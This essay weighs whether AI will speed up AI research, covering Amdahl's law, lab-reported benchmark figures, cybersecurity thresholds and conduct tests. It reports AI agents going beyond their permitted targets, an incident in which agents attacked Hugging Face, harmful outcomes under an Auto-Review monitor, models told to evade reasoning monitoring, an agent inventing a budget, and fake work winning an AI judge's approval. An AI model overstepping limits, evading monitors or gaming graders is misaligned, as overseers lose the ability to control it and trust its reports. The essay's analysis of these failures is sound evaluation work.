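Forecasts of very rapid AI progress often depend on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems take over the research that produces better AI systems. The newsletter AI as Normal Technology, whose writers helped run the shadow evaluations, argues that open-ended work could hold this process back, because people would still have to do the work that isn't automated, however fast the automated work gets.

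Engineers know the arithmetic as Amdahl's law. Let f be the share of research time that AI can speed up and s the factor by which it does so. A project that used to take one unit of time now takes (1 − f) for the unchanged part and f/s for the rest:

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

If AI makes 90% of the work 100 times faster, the whole project takes 0.1 + 0.009 = 0.109 of the original time, so it is about nine times faster.

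| Share of the work that AI speeds up | Overall gain if that share is 100 times faster | Overall gain if it takes no time at all |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.0 times | 2 times |
| 90% | 9.2 times | 10 times |
| 99% | 50 times | 100 times |

The newsletter concludes that if many hard bottlenecks remain, even a hundredfold gain elsewhere would produce only a small overall speed-up. This is right if AI handles half the work. But if it handles 90%, a field would complete ten years of research in about 13 months, a speed-up most people would call large. The disagreement is therefore mostly about how much of the work is hard to automate, which benchmarks don't measure.

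The formula also assumes that researchers keep doing the same mix of work. If experiments became almost free, a laboratory could test every promising idea and would need less judgement about which one to try, though the cost of computing power limits how far this could go. People also have to check what agents produce, which reduces the gain. If AI takes over half the work but checking takes a fifth as long as that half used to, the overall speedup falls from 2 times to about 1.7 times.

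Those who expect faster progress can point out that much AI research already has a clear measure of success, such as how quickly a model runs or how well it scores after training. In April 2026, OpenAI reported that its coding agent had studied weeks of usage data and written new rules for dividing work between chips, which made models produce text more than 20% faster. Recognizing this as an improvement doesn't require good judgment about which research questions to pursue, and a faster model makes every later experiment that uses it cheaper to run.

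AI as Normal Technology accepts that agents are already speeding up this kind of work and expects rapid progress on it to continue, but doubts that such gains add up to broad self-improvement. It adds that people often recognise a bottleneck only after removing the one before it. Few foresaw, for instance, how important the supply of good training environments or electricity would become. But it leaves open whether agents' weakness at open-ended research is a bottleneck. If companies can get most of the gains from measurable tasks, two rejected papers matter much less.

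### What the laboratories report

The laboratories have published their own figures, which outsiders can't fully check. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.5 scored 73.1% on Expert-SWE, an internal coding benchmark whose tasks it estimates would take a person a median of 20 hours. But when OpenAI's staff gave agents research tasks from their own work in 2026, the agents succeeded on only 35% of those that would take a person four to eight hours. The two figures involve different tasks and possibly different models, so the difference between them isn't a clean measure of the gap. It does suggest that a forecaster shouldn't use a coding score in the formula as the share of research that AI can do.

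Other internal figures are even harder to convert into an overall speed-up. More than 85% of OpenAI's employees used its coding agent every week in April, but a weekly user might save one hour a week or half their working time. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model completed 40.9% of the company's internal data science tasks, up from 30.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol. To measure the overall speed-up, a company would have to time whole projects with and without agents, including the hours people spend giving instructions and fixing mistakes.

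Benchmark development is a small example of this. When pressed for a number in the Epoch AI podcast, Adamczewski guessed that AI doubles his speed, but added that people are bad at estimating this. Burnham said that AI can help write the programs that check solutions in his collection of unsolved mathematics problems, but that the work still takes time because mathematicians have to think of suitable problems and he reviews every one himself.

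### Safety decisions after a test reaches 100%

A developer deciding whether to release a model has to judge what the model could do in the wrong hands and how it will behave in ordinary use. With a major model, developers usually publish a system card that describes their tests and safeguards. OpenAI's policy on severe risks, the Preparedness Framework, sets capability thresholds that call for stronger safeguards. Under this policy, OpenAI rated GPT-5.5 "High" on cybersecurity and GPT-6 Astra "Critical", the level above.

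Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. A perfect score doesn't show how far the model's ability exceeds what the test requires. Astra's training data might also have described some of the flaws. OpenAI therefore built a new version of the test from flaws found in the previous three months. Astra scored 39.0% on it, compared with 5.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

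So OpenAI still had a scored test on which models could improve, but a score of 39% doesn't show whether a model is too dangerous to release without restrictions. Someone has to judge what real attackers could do with that ability, and OpenAI also relied on expert-led assessments for this. With its usual safeguards off, Astra could find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected browsers and operating systems. As with the warning to Apple, showing that something was possible was enough to justify a precaution. OpenAI launched a version of Astra that refuses the more advanced cybersecurity tasks, and planned to loosen the restrictions for defenders later.

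Outsiders can rerun a benchmark, but they can't easily repeat an expert's judgement or tell how much the company's interest in a release affected it. METR faced a similar problem with GPT-5.6 Sol, whose time horizon was too uncertain to support a conclusion by itself.

### What a good score leaves unknown about conduct

Questions about conduct are harder to settle with a demonstration, because a model that behaves well in one run may not in the next. After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI built a test in which a model faces a very difficult or impossible task and is able to go beyond what it is allowed to do. Without production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its permitted target in 48% of cases and GPT-6 Astra in none.

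This is a large improvement, but the announcement doesn't give the number of attempts, so it's unclear how low the true rate is. Zero violations in 100 attempts would mean, with 95% confidence, that the true rate could still be as high as about 3%. With 1,000 attempts, it could be 0.3%, and at that rate a company that gave a model 10,000 similar tasks a day might see 30 violations a day. The designers also built the test around a failure they already knew about, so it can't show what an agent will do in other situations after days of work.

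Adding a safeguard helps less than multiplying the published rates would suggest. In another of OpenAI's tests, which uses computer tasks chosen to provoke harmful behaviour, Auto-Review is a separate check on the agent's actions:

| Model | Harmful outcomes without Auto-Review | With Auto-Review |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 22.0% | 4.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2.4% | 1.8% |

Auto-Review prevented about four fifths of Sol's failures but only a quarter of Astra's. If it had also prevented four fifths of Astra's, Astra's failure rate would have fallen to about 0.5%. The difference could partly be noise, since Astra had few failures before review. Better training may also remove the obvious failures first and leave those a reviewer is least likely to catch.

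Reading the logs may also become harder. When OpenAI instructed the models to evade monitoring in tests, it found Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than Sol's. It attributes this partly to Astra's ability to solve problems in fewer written steps. Astra still seemed to have difficulty hiding the reasoning that complex tasks require. This is somewhat reassuring for long runs, where most tasks are complex.

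OpenAI continues to monitor Astra's reasoning and actions after release, using software that can stop activity that appears unauthorised. In effect, deployment is a further evaluation, but one that affects real users and other people. This makes sense for failures the company can interrupt and reverse, but it's a poor substitute for earlier testing when a single action could do lasting damage.

### Whether the gap will close

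There is a good case that the gap between benchmarks and open-ended work is temporary. The worst behaviors seen in the AI Village in early 2025, such as inventing a budget, had largely faded in newer models by the end of the year. The best RLI score has risen more than sixfold since launch. Burnham says that coding agents have become useful well beyond the tasks in public benchmarks, and suspects that companies achieved this partly by training on many more kinds of task than outsiders see.

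Developers are also working on the failures that long runs have exposed. According to OpenAI, earlier models sometimes treated a new message from the user as a new goal and dropped the original request, and Astra does this less. Astra can also keep notes and search its earlier work when its context fills up, whereas previous models had only a summary. Both changes address problems that ruined weeks of work in the Village, though the evidence that they succeed comes from OpenAI, which sells the model.

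Developers can train models on any kind of work that evaluators can grade, and the range of such work is growing. Artificial Analysis now has a legal test that gives no credit to a document with a serious invented claim, even if it meets every other requirement. Another of its tests grades an agent's code on whether a software project's maintainers would accept it, the same standard that revealed the weakness of SWE-bench scores. Epoch AI proposes using existing contests and journals, which would let evaluators grade more kinds of work.

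But the grading itself has to be right. The RLI's AI judge matched human graders on the models used to calibrate it, then accepted two to three times as much work as it should have from the next models. Training an agent to satisfy such a judge would reward the attractive fake picture of the bathroom along with accurate renderings. Human graders would catch more of the fakes, but they are slow, and training through rewards needs a very large number of grades.

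Adamczewski suspects that long, real-world work is hard to turn into a test, which also counts against the optimistic case. If he is right, each new benchmark will close part of the gap but leave out whatever its designers couldn't grade.

Mazeika and colleagues dropped from the RLI any project that required conversation with a client or a long wait for results, because they couldn't grade such projects in a standard way. Developers face the same difficulty when they look for training tasks. A simulator can compress a year of business into a few hours, but someone has to program how its customers behave. Agents may therefore improve more slowly at keeping clients satisfied over many months than at producing a 3D model that a grader can inspect the same day.
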